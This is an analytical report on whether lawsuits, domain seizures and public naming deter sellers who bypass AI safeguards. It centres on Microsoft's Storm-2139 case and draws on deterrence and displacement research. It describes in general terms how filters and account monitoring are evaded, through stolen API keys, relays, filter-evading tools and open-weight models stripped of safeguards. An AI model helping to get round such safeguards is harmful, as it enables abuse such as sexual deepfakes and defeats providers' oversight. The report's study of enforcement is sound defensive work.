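# Do lawsuits, takedowns and public naming deter sellers of tools that bypass AI safeguards?

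## What is sold, and what can be done against the sellers

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to AI models that write text, produce images and write computer code. To prevent misuse, they filter inputs and outputs, train models to refuse certain requests, monitor for abuse, and set rules about who may hold an account. Other sellers now offer tools for getting around these safeguards, or ready-made access that bypasses them, often through accounts that belong to someone else.

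AI companies and prosecutors have sued sellers, obtained court orders that take away their web addresses, and published their names. Microsoft announced one such lawsuit in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), and said it was suing to stop the defendants, dismantle their operation and deter others from doing the same. Evidence that a lawsuit dismantled an operation is easy to find, but evidence that it deterred anyone is much harder to find. The difference depends on what the sellers sell and what a court order does to them.

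### Makers, resellers and buyers

Microsoft calls the network in that lawsuit Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. By Microsoft's account, the creators wrote the tools, the providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and the users made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Most of the trade can be divided the same way, though one person can fill two of the roles.

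Buyers want different things. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) lists seven unidentified users as defendants. Microsoft alleged that four of them had made harmful images. It said the other three had entered its systems unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Those three may just have wanted free use of an expensive service.

### Four products

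Storm-2139 allegedly sold access to commercial AI models with the safeguards evaded. The buyer uses a model running on the provider's computers, through a tool meant to keep the provider's filters from blocking forbidden requests. Every request passes through the provider's service, which gives the provider grounds to sue. Microsoft pleaded computer fraud against the people who, it says, used stolen credentials, including buyers. Against the alleged makers and resellers, it also pleaded a US copyright rule that bans trafficking in tools for breaking digital locks. Its theory is that the filter software is a copyrighted work and the system of customer keys is the lock. Microsoft brought the trafficking claim, but no computer-fraud claim, against an alleged tool author in Hong Kong whose version of the software, it says, worked with Google's cloud. So a company can at least try to sue a tool's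 author without alleging that the author broke into the company's systems.

Discounted access is a different business. Some of it is LLMjacking, in which a thief uses stolen credentials or someone else's exposed server to run AI models, and often resells the access. Some of it goes through relays, services that pass customers' requests to AI providers through pooled accounts. Relay customers want lower prices, easier payment and models that providers do not offer in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces part of the demand to academic researchers in places such as China, where the leading American companies restrict access. The provider's filters and refusals still apply to these requests, but the provider can no longer see who is making them, so its account rules and monitoring stop working properly.

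A provider can sue a thief for computer fraud, but against a relay that pools validly opened accounts it must rely mainly on its contract terms. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access for other uses, 93% of them created in 2026. One project uses the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to power programming tools. Of the 62 AI services whose terms they could check, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved. A lawsuit can close a commercial relay if the provider can find the operator, but it does much less against free code, which anyone can copy and which earns no income to cut off.

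Sellers market branded chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT to criminals, promising help with fraud or malicious code. Whether an AI company can sue depends on the underlying model. If the chatbot forwards requests to a commercial model, the company has the same claims as it would against anyone else who sells access that evades its controls. If the chatbot runs on a model that the seller downloaded, there may be no account, bypassed access control or contract to sue over, which probably leaves the matter to prosecutors. Buyers also have alternatives to the commercial products. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found experienced users on underground forums teaching newcomers to build cheap ones.

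Those alternatives are built from open-weight models, which developers let anyone download and run privately, with the safeguards removed. Lin and colleagues used records of which models were derived from which to classify 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of such files, and labelled 11,598 as lacking safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all lacked safeguards. The 11,598 also include a base model, downloaded over 19 million times, that never had any moderation built in.

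Lawsuits can do little here. Some model developers could sue over licences. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the open models without safeguards behind the web applications they studied were being used in breach of their licence terms. But a third of the models had already spread to five other platforms, and a court order cannot recall copies on private computers.

### A civil takedown, step by step

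Lawsuits of this kind in the United States usually begin in secret. The plaintiff rarely knows who runs the service, so it sues "John Does", placeholders for people it hopes to identify later, and asks the judge to seal the file so that the operators have no time to move. The court papers on Microsoft's notice page *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show the pace of such a case. That case concerns two families of malicious software, not AI safeguards, but Microsoft used the same procedure against Storm-2139.

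On June 10, 2026, Microsoft filed its sealed complaint against five John Does in Miami and asked to serve the papers electronically and begin collecting evidence early. The judge granted both requests the next day and issued a temporary restraining order. According to a summary of the federal rule on the law-firm page Florida Justice, a judge can issue this emergency order without hearing the other side, and it lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it.

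In practice, companies that are not accused of wrongdoing must carry out the order. A registrar sells each web address, and a registry runs all addresses with the same ending, such as .com or .org. In a 2021 case over look-alike addresses, a Virginia court told registrars to disable the domains and block any change or transfer until they expired, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021). CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the court in the Storm-2139 case let Microsoft redirect the seized domain's traffic to its own servers for analysis.

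Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because the registries for .org and .net are in Reston, Virginia. A seller who uses a domain ending run from a country that does not cooperate with American courts is much harder to reach through the registry.

The case is unsealed next. In Miami, Microsoft asked the court to open the file on June 23 and posted its public notice on June 24. Defendants have 21 days from service to answer. Twenty-seven days after the filing, on July 7, the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which keeps the restrictions in place while the case runs. To get one, the plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. In a New York case over fraudulent software certificates, the judge also counted the failure of Microsoft's own countermeasures in favour of an order. Microsoft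 had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 and the sellers had carried on, according to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*.

Early evidence-gathering, which lawyers call expedited discovery, lets the plaintiff demand records from hosting firms, registrars and similar companies. If the records lead to a person, the plaintiff files an amended complaint that replaces "Doe" with the person's name. In the Storm-2139 case this took ten weeks. Microsoft named alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid entanglement with a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile.

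Many defendants never answer. A court clerk then records a default, and a judge can afterwards enter a default judgment, which is a ruling for the plaintiff because the other side did not defend itself (Federal Judicial Center, 2024). A judge can also cancel a default. In Google's lawsuit against two alleged botnet operators, the judge did so when the two appeared and argued that Google had not served them properly, but later entered judgment against them (SDNY Blog, *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*).

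The last step is a permanent injunction. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York used one to end a case against the unidentified operators of Necurs, a network of more than nine million infected computers, more than eighteen months after the restraining order. The judge gave Microsoft ownership of the seized domain and told registries to block, for 25 months, a list of other addresses that the malicious software would generate. A defendant abroad who ignores such a judgment loses the domain and perhaps little else, unless they have assets or travel plans within reach of an American court.

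The judge found that without a permanent injunction, Necurs would regain access to the infected machines and start operating again. Microsoft also plans on the assumption that operators will not be deterred. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes court-monitor programmes that let the company take down replacement infrastructure as it appears, in one case for more than three years.

### How a criminal seizure differs

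In a criminal seizure, the government does not need to name a defendant or show that a particular company suffered harm. Investigators swear an affidavit, a judge signs a warrant, and the site's visitors see a notice from the Justice Department. The Justice Department treated the domains of LabHost, a service for running fake websites that steal passwords, as property used to commit crimes. Prosecutors may therefore be able to act against a criminal chatbot where an AI company has no claim of its own. They can also seek arrests and prison sentences, which a civil plaintiff cannot.

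Criminal and civil actions often run side by side. In May 2025 the Justice Department seized five domains belonging to LummaC2, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals, while Microsoft targeted 2,300 more through a civil lawsuit. A civil case can also come before a criminal one. In November 2024 Microsoft seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison.

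### Disruption, deterrence and displacement

Criminologists have separate terms for the possible effects of a takedown. The table applies them to an invented case in which a court seizes the domain of seller A, who offers AI access through stolen keys, and the plaintiff publishes A's name.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A loss of capacity or income, whether or not anyone loses the will to continue | A takes no orders for a week, then reopens at a new address |
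| Specific deterrence | A person who has suffered punishment or a threat offends less afterwards | A closes the business for good |
| General deterrence | Other people offend less because they see the punishment or threat | B, whom nobody has sued, reads about the case and quits |
| Restrictive deterrence | Offenders continue, but less often, more cautiously or on a smaller scale | C stops advertising and sells only to known customers |
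| Displacement | Activity moves to another seller, place, method or target | A's customers buy from D, or switch to a downloaded model |
| Diffusion of benefits | Activity also falls where nobody took action | Sales drop on a second forum that the court order did not touch |

The categories overlap in practice. If C moves from a public website to a private chat group, the move is both caution and a change of place. Whether it counts as a success depends on how many customers C loses by moving.

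A website going offline is evidence of disruption at most, because a registry can disable its address regardless of what the owner decides. The owner's response is better evidence of whether the seizure deterred them. According to the Justice Department, agents seized two LummaC2 domains on May 19, 2025. The administrators told their customers about three new ones on May 20, and agents seized those a day later. The number of live domains fell to zero twice in three days, though the same administrators were behind all five.

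In December 2023 Microsoft seized the websites of Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and reported that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately afterwards. Most plaintiffs offer less evidence than this, but the figure is Microsoft's own, and we would expect a drop right after a seizure even if every seller meant to come back. To know whether the seizure deterred them, we would need traffic data from the following months.

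### What to measure

The number of active sellers is the obvious first measure of deterrence, as long as the count follows people or brands when they change addresses and includes sellers whom nobody sued. If only the defendant disappears, the evidence that the lawsuit deterred other sellers is weak.

Prices help explain a fall in sales. If sellers leave or charge more for the added risk, prices should rise as sales fall. If both fall, buyers have probably been scared off or found something cheaper. Counts of visits, orders or requests to the models must also cover the closed service's successors and rivals, because one seller's total can't show whether customers moved elsewhere.

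The number of new sellers may be the best measure of general deterrence. Disruption cannot explain a fall in that number, because people who have not started selling have no domain or income to lose. Fear could explain it, but so could stronger safeguards that make the business less profitable. To distinguish between the two, a study would need a comparison group or a long run of data from before the lawsuit.

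Safeguards exist to prevent harmful output, which is also the hardest outcome to observe. A provider can count the forbidden images or malicious code made on its own service, but not what former customers make at home on downloaded models. A lawsuit that pushed customers to those models would therefore look like a success in the provider's records.

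## What deterrence theory predicts

According to Mears and Stafford's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), Cesare Beccaria and then Jeremy Bentham first formally stated deterrence theory in the eighteenth century. They argued that punishment prevents more crime when it is more certain, more severe and swifter. A lawsuit against a bypass seller can be severe without being certain, because the plaintiff may win a judgment for millions of dollars but have little chance of ever finding the seller. To predict its effect, we need to know how certainty and severity combine.

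### Becker's model

In the economist Gary Becker's model (*Crime and Punishment*, 1968), a person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using the same time and resources in other ways. Becker saw no need for a special criminal motive, because differences in people's costs and benefits could explain why only some become criminals.

If Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money and U the person's utility function, the expected utility of the offence is

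p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payoff, this reduces to Y − pf. If the person could earn W in other ways, they offend when Y − W is greater than pf, meaning the extra gain from offending exceeds the probability of punishment times its cost.

Raising the chance of conviction by 10 percent deters a risk-neutral person as much as raising the size of the punishment by 10 percent. A person who likes risk responds more to the chance of conviction, and one who dislikes it responds more to the size of the punishment. Judges and lawyers commonly held that the chance of conviction deters more, so Becker inferred that offenders on balance like risk.

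The essay also gives an argument for punishing a few people very heavily. Catching offenders is expensive but raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best to catch almost none of them and fine the few it catches enormously. A company that cannot afford to sue every seller might reason the same way, but the argument works only if the offender pays.

### An invented reseller

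Suppose a reseller of AI access lives in a country whose courts do not enforce American judgments. All figures here are invented. The reseller earns $40,000 a year from the trade and could earn $32,000 in legal work, so the trade is worth an extra $8,000 a year. A plaintiff who identifies the reseller can collect $10,000 from a payment account. Exposure would cost the reseller another $150,000 in lost work, closed accounts, cancelled travel and trouble with the local police. Being identified would therefore cost the reseller $160,000.

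| Case | Chance of identification in a year | Judgment on paper | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | $1 million | $4,800 | Keeps selling |
| Larger judgment | 3% | $20 million | $4,800 | Keeps selling |
| Better detection | 6% | $1 million | $9,600 | Quits |

The larger judgment does not raise the reseller's expected cost, because the plaintiff still collects only $10,000. If the plaintiff could collect the full $1 million, the expected cost at a 3% chance of identification would be $34,500, and the reseller would quit at once. The reseller breaks even at a 5% chance, so a small rise from 3% is enough to make it quit.

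That result depends on how much the reseller earns and how much exposure would cost them. A reseller who earns $100,000 a year would carry on until the chance of identification reached 42.5%, so a small rise in that chance mainly removes sellers who were barely better off in the trade. If exposure cost the first reseller only $15,000 instead of $150,000, perhaps because they have no lawful career to lose, the break-even point would rise from 5% to 32%.

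In the model, a domain seizure instead lowers Y. At a 3% chance of identification, the first reseller is $3,200 a year better off selling than working legally. A seizure that cost a month of sales, about $3,300, would cancel that advantage, even if the plaintiff didn't know who the reseller was. The reseller may still stay in business, expecting sales to recover, so the lasting effect depends on how quickly customers find the new address.

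### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on ordinary crime also suggests that larger penalties add little deterrence. In *Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of policing and imprisonment. Studies of changes in police presence consistently found deterrent effects, while studies of lengthening already long sentences found a modest effect at most.

In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin defined certainty more narrowly. The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, that they then prosecute, that a court convicts, and that a sanction follows. Almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the first step, getting caught. In a civil case, the closest equivalent is identifying the seller. A default judgment is one of the last steps, and there is little evidence that making those steps more likely deters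 anyone.

The studies of punishment severity that Nagin found most convincing gave mixed results. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group who did not, though the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, harsher federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not measurably drop when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts.

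Nagin reads a randomised trial on people who owed court-ordered fines as showing that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant. In the trial, the threat of imminent jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the jail term was short. A seller abroad who ignores an American civil judgment may face nothing comparable.

There is much less evidence on the speed of punishment, which is hard to measure. Nagin notes that its effect is unclear even in theory, because people gain by putting off a fine but may prefer to get other punishments over with. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, nonetheless ranks speed below certainty but above severity. In civil takedowns, sellers lose their domains quickly, but judgments take much longer.

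Nagin's work gives another reason to consider naming and monitoring separately from the judgment. People fear informal consequences, such as the anger of family and the loss of social or economic standing, which may far exceed the legal penalty and begin with the arrest. Public naming can impose some of these consequences even where a court cannot collect any money.

The other is that police seem to deter mainly as what Nagin calls sentinels, whose visible presence stops a crime before it happens. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Selling AI access online is closer to fraud than to street robbery, so we expect visible policing to affect it less. The nearest thing to a sentinel is probably the AI provider's own monitoring.

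### Perceived risk

Sellers do not know the probability that a plaintiff will find them, so they act on a guess. According to Tyler, perceived risk influences behaviour more than actual risk does. *Arrested Development*, an article on policing and perceptions of risk, says deterrence policy depends on the assumption that perceived risk rises and falls with actual risk. Earlier studies had found no link between the two. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research arm of the US Justice Department, harsher penalties fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes.

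People do not always change their behaviour when they think punishment has become more likely. One study in Nagin's review found that young men put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of criminal majority, but it found no convincing evidence that their behaviour changed. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

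Tyler also reports one researcher's suggestion that risks below about 30% have little or no effect on behaviour. In the invented example above, going from 3% to 6% doubles the expected penalty in Becker's model, but a seller who ignores any risk below 30% would not react. The 30% threshold may not hold for this trade, but if something like it does, an occasional lawsuit will do very little to deter sellers.

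Publicity can temporarily raise perceived risk above the true level. In a study of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell at first, then returned to their earlier level as drivers realised that the chance of being caught was still low. Sellers of AI access can learn the same way, by watching what happens to the alleged Storm-2139 developers Microsoft has named and to rivals who are still trading. News of one case may affect sellers very differently depending on where they are, because a seller in Britain has more reason to worry about an American judgment than a seller in Iran.

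Naming probably works better as a threat than as a punishment. Once a company has published someone's name, that person has suffered much of the informal sanction, and quitting won't undo it. They may still fear arrest or a second lawsuit, since both are easier once they have been identified. Sellers who are still anonymous may stop, or they may hide better. Hiding better is restrictive deterrence if it loses them customers, but it also makes them harder to identify.

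Tyler notes that deterrence works better on crimes people commit for money than on crimes of emotion. This is one finding that favours the companies, because most resellers sell to make money.

### Why a seller might move, or stop

In some theories of crime, offenders have a fixed drive to offend, or a fixed income to maintain, so blocking one opportunity just sends them to another. Rational-choice theorists think an offender moves to the next-best crime only if it is still worth the risk and effort. Situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, relies on the rational-choice view.

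Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, gives examples in which offenders did not move on to other crimes. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell and there was no sign of a shift to bank robbery. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up because it was an easy way to make money.

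Guerette says displacement is more likely when offenders are highly motivated, know the alternatives and have other opportunities nearby. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to move than opportunists. A professional reseller of AI access fits that description well, because they already know how to advertise and take payments and can easily register a new web address. Rivals often keep street dealers out of new areas, but a reseller can open a new chat channel without forcing out a competitor. A student who resells spare credit as a sideline has much less reason to start again.

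The benefits of a crackdown can spread beyond its targets for related reasons. Offenders may overestimate how far the crackdown reaches, or decide the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort. Someone who sells illicit access to Google's models could read about Microsoft's lawsuit and assume Google will sue next.

### How often displacement happens

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which included 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Researchers found displacement in 26% of those checks and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes of the effects, displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the prevention measures.

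The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of these examinations by type:

| Type of change | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

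The overall balance comes from the first row. Of the other 300 examinations, 28% found displacement and only 17% found diffusion. Those rows may be a better guide to online sellers, who can adapt in ways that have little to do with geography. A seller who loses a domain can switch to a chat channel (a change of method) or to another provider's models (a change of target).

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says many of the studies behind these figures had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. The review also left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, which are more like a seizure than better locks are. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) later covered 44 studies of policing, pooled the results of 16 and found diffusion more likely than displacement, but those studies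 were about physical places. Guerette warns that offenders who move to another jurisdiction, or into internet fraud, may disappear from the data, so the true rate of displacement could be higher.

### Measuring displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in the place where activity may have gone with the change in the place that enforcers targeted:

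(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the targeted area, B is the area activity may move to, and C is a control area that the action should not affect. The numbers 0 and 1 mean before and after the action.

Suppose a service handled 100 orders a week before it was seized and its remnants handle 50 afterwards. Weekly orders at a rival rise from 100 to 120, and those in a control market stay at 1,000. The numerator of the formula is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, and the denominator is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The quotient is −0.4, which means 40% of the reduction was displaced, since the seizure removed 50 orders and 20 of them reappeared at the rival.

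A quotient above zero indicates diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means it cancelled all of it. These readings apply only if activity in A fell relative to the control, because otherwise there was no gain to cancel.

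The control market can change the conclusion. If its orders had fallen to 800 because demand was shrinking everywhere, the same counts at A and B would give 0.05 / −0.0375, or about −1.33. We would then conclude that the seizure had achieved nothing overall, since the rival gained more than the seizure took away.

It is hard to find a good control for online sellers, because sellers everywhere can read about a lawsuit within hours, and fear of being sued may reduce activity in the control market too. Real deterrence would then appear in the quotient as a general decline in demand. B is also hard to choose, because customers may move to a private chat group or a downloaded model that researchers can't observe.

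The quotient is also hard to interpret when the numbers are small. In the example above, the rival's 20 extra orders could be a normal weekly fluctuation, and we can't tell from the −0.4 how likely that is. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that confidence intervals cannot be calculated for the quotient and proposes a different statistic that allows them.

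### Concentrating enforcement

Companies and prosecutors can pursue only a few sellers at a time. The policy scholar Mark Kleiman, whose 2009 work Tyler draws on, argued for concentrating enforcement on a few targets.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 sellers and that plaintiffs can identify and pursue five a year. If they choose at random, each seller faces a 5% risk, which many may ignore. If they announce that they will pursue the ten largest, each of those faces a 50% risk. If six of the ten quit, the plaintiffs can pursue the remaining four and one other seller. They can then make the same threat to the next ten. A threat that people believe takes few cases to enforce, because few people defy it.

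Boston police tried something similar in Operation Ceasefire. They called violent youth gangs to meetings and told them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Many American cities copied the approach. Evaluations of these programmes varied. Nagin endorses an account of the one in High Point, North Carolina, in which very large early estimates of its effect gave way to far more modest ones.

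The main objection is that new sellers may replace old ones faster than anyone can watch them. Kleiman recognised this problem in drug markets, where a new dealer easily replaces one who goes to prison. Tyler reports Kleiman's estimate that imprisonment lowers the overall crime rate by only about 6%, because someone else usually takes the opportunity. Guerette calls this replacement, as distinct from displacement, in which the same person moves.

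Replacement is probably faster online. Nearly all the free-access projects that Hou and colleagues examined were less than a year old. Microsoft needed ten weeks to name its Storm-2139 defendants, and the ten largest sellers might have changed by then. The Boston police also knew which gangs to call to a meeting, whereas an AI company often does not know who the sellers are. It has to make its threat in public and hope that the sellers believe it.

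Enforcers could avoid part of this problem by tying the threat to conduct instead of particular people. The Boston warning applied to whichever gang turned violent next. AI companies could announce that they will always pursue whoever is the largest seller of stolen credentials. Newcomers who took over the old seller's customers would then take on the risk as well, so some might choose to stay small.

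Whether that is practical depends on how concentrated the trade is. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police, so it was worthwhile to concentrate patrols on them. If a few tool authors or credential thieves supply most resellers, five cases a year could seriously damage the trade. If hundreds of interchangeable sellers each have a few customers, there is no small group to threaten.

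## Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139, and actions against sexual deepfake sites

In its lawsuit against Storm-2139, Microsoft named four alleged developers and suppliers and left the customers anonymous. It also published some of what members of the group wrote about the lawsuit, which shows a little of how the sellers reacted. American authorities have acted against websites that make or publish sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Outside researchers have measured traffic to some sites of this kind, but there are no comparable figures for Storm-2139.

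### From stolen keys to a seized website

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to prove that it comes from a real account. According to Microsoft's amended complaint, thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them. In its public announcement, Microsoft wrote that the group had collected credentials exposed in public sources.

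The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells the use of OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. The defendants allegedly used it to make thousands of harmful images.

Microsoft first responded by cancelling the stolen keys and issuing new ones. It told the court that the abuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. According to Microsoft slides on the website of NCSL, an association of American state legislatures, the company replaced 379 keys. The slides also list, without dates, stronger guardrails, new alerts in Microsoft's security software and new internal tools for detecting fraud.

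Microsoft sued about three months later, on December 19, 2024. By then the abuse it describes in most detail had already ended because the keys no longer worked. Microsoft alleged that the defendants kept communicating to further their scheme until at least January 2025, but it gave no count of images or requests for those later months. The lawsuit may have prevented new thefts, but it could not have caused the abuse to stop in September.

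A federal judge in eastern Virginia, Michael Nachmanoff, let Microsoft seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's amended complaint asks the court to isolate only one address by name, a node in the group's relay network. Users could get part of the software from a public text-sharing site, and several versions of the relay code were on public code-sharing sites. Seizing the domain closed one route to the service but did not remove those copies.

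Most of the defendants appeared to live abroad, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court should hear the case. It argued that the group had chosen one .org and one .net address, that anyone who used either relied on registry computers in Reston, and that such skilled operators must have known this. It also alleged that the group copied its images to a rented Amazon server in Virginia.

Microsoft also had a fallback argument for jurisdiction. A federal procedural rule lets an American court hear a federal claim against a foreigner who has substantial dealings with the country as a whole but too few with any single state to be sued there. To show such dealings, Microsoft listed five American companies whose services the defendants had allegedly used.

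If courts accept the registry argument, it would cover a large share of the world's websites, because the company that runs .net also runs .com. The judge's early orders are weak evidence that courts would accept it, because judges usually decide such emergency requests without hearing from the other side. A defendant who appeared might well object that choosing a common web address does not amount to doing business in Virginia.

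### Seven claims and four names

Microsoft filed its amended complaint on February 27, 2025, with five claims under federal law and two under Virginia law. In the table, "the four main suppliers" means the alleged participants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Austria.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Entering its computers with stolen keys | The four main suppliers and all seven users |
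| Circumvention, under copyright law | Getting past the key system and the content filters | The four main suppliers and all seven users |
| Trafficking in circumvention tools, under copyright law | Making or supplying the means to do so | The four main suppliers and the alleged tool author in Hong Kong |
| False designation of origin, under trademark law | Making or spreading harmful images that carry Microsoft's name in their hidden data | The four main suppliers and four users |
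| Racketeering | Running a joint enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access codes | The four main suppliers, the Hong Kong author and four users |
| Trespass to chattels, under state law | Interfering with its computers without permission | The four main suppliers and all seven users |
| Tortious interference, under state law | Deliberately using up what its customers had paid for | The four main suppliers and all seven users |

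The trademark claim arose from a safeguard in the Azure OpenAI Service, which puts a hidden label in the images it makes so that people can check where they came from. Images made with stolen keys therefore carried Microsoft's name, and Microsoft argued that this could mislead people about its connection with them. The label may also have helped Microsoft find the group, which it traced partly with tools for checking where content came from, according to Tech Edition (2025).

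Racketeering law lets a plaintiff ask for triple damages, and it treats the tool's author, reseller and buyer as members of a single enterprise. For each of its two copyright claims, Microsoft asked for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 per violation, and it alleged at least 2,500 violations. For 2,500 violations, that is $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. Microsoft did not give a total for its actual losses. The computer-fraud claim required a loss of only $5,000 within a year, and Microsoft said that months of work by staff and lawyers had cost far more.

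Microsoft named four of the five alleged suppliers and tool authors, but not the one in Austria. It did not name the users either, but said three of them were in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

Microsoft dropped the person in Illinois, who allegedly had access to the relay software, from the case "without prejudice", so it can sue them again. It did this out of caution, because civil and criminal cases over the same conduct tend to interfere with each other. The defendant may refuse to testify in the civil case for fear of helping the prosecution, and the exchange of evidence may reveal what prosecutors know.

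Microsoft withheld the identity of a person in Florida for similar reasons. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* attributed the decision not to name either American to pending criminal investigations. Microsoft wrote only of "potential" investigations, so there may have been no investigation yet.

As a result, the public heard least about the two people whom American prosecutors could most easily reach. Other sellers saw Microsoft name four people in places where American judgments are not automatically enforceable, which was a much weaker warning than an arrest in Illinois would have been.

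### Microsoft's evidence of deterrence

The announcement of the amended complaint included screenshots of the group's reactions. After the filings became public in January 2025, people in channels Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. They shared what they believed was the real name of one alleged developer and joked that the developer had leaked it on software sites. Others posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

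The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed other members. One email, dated January 11, the day after the filings became public, accused another person of using and selling access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Another described a relay with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys. Microsoft concluded from all this that legal action can disrupt a criminal network and create a "powerful deterrent impact among its members".

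Some of this fits deterrence theory. The people in those channels clearly worried about being identified, which seems to be the step that matters most for deterrence, and they had reason to worry. According to slides on NCSL's website, the seizure gave Microsoft further evidence, and the company then identified the developers behind the tools. Within ten weeks, defendants who had been anonymous were publicly named.

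The quarrels may also have damaged the group. Storm-2139 allegedly depended on cooperation between people who wrote tools, people who had stolen keys and people who ran the relays. That cooperation gets harder if they suspect each other of informing, even when none of them is frightened enough to quit.

But nobody in the published messages said they had stopped selling or planned to. Fear of being found can just as easily lead a seller to hide better, and research on other crimes has found that some people's sense of risk rose without any clear change in their behaviour. The attack on the lawyers looks more like defiance, since whoever posted their details presumably felt safe enough to retaliate against a company that was reading the channel.

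The accusing emails are ambiguous too. A frightened member might inform on the others in the hope of lenient treatment, but a competitor might write the same email to put a rival out of business, and a lawsuit gives competitors somewhere to send it. The email about the large relay seems at least partly a complaint about dishonest trading, since its author also accused the operators of lying about where their keys came from. The discussion-board posts were anonymous, so the people who wrote them may have been customers or onlookers rather than sellers.

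Microsoft also chose which messages to publish. It showed a handful and did not report how many it had collected, how many people had written them, or what the rest were about. It wanted the lawsuit to discourage others, so it had an interest in showing that it did. This doesn't make the messages false, but Microsoft could have picked a few alarmed posts from hundreds of indifferent ones.

The period was also short, with only 48 days between the unsealing and the announcement. Any fear may have faded afterwards, as it did in the drunk-driving crackdown, and a seller who went quiet in January 2025 might have returned in April.

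The biggest gap is that Microsoft published no measure of abuse, though it probably could have. According to the complaint, the Azure OpenAI Service automatically sorts prompts and images by type and severity of harm, looks for patterns of misuse by each customer, and by default stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. A monthly count of forbidden requests made with stolen keys, from mid-2024 through 2025, would have been a reasonable test. Even with that count, it would have been hard to attribute any fall to the lawsuit because of the stronger guardrails and fraud detection.

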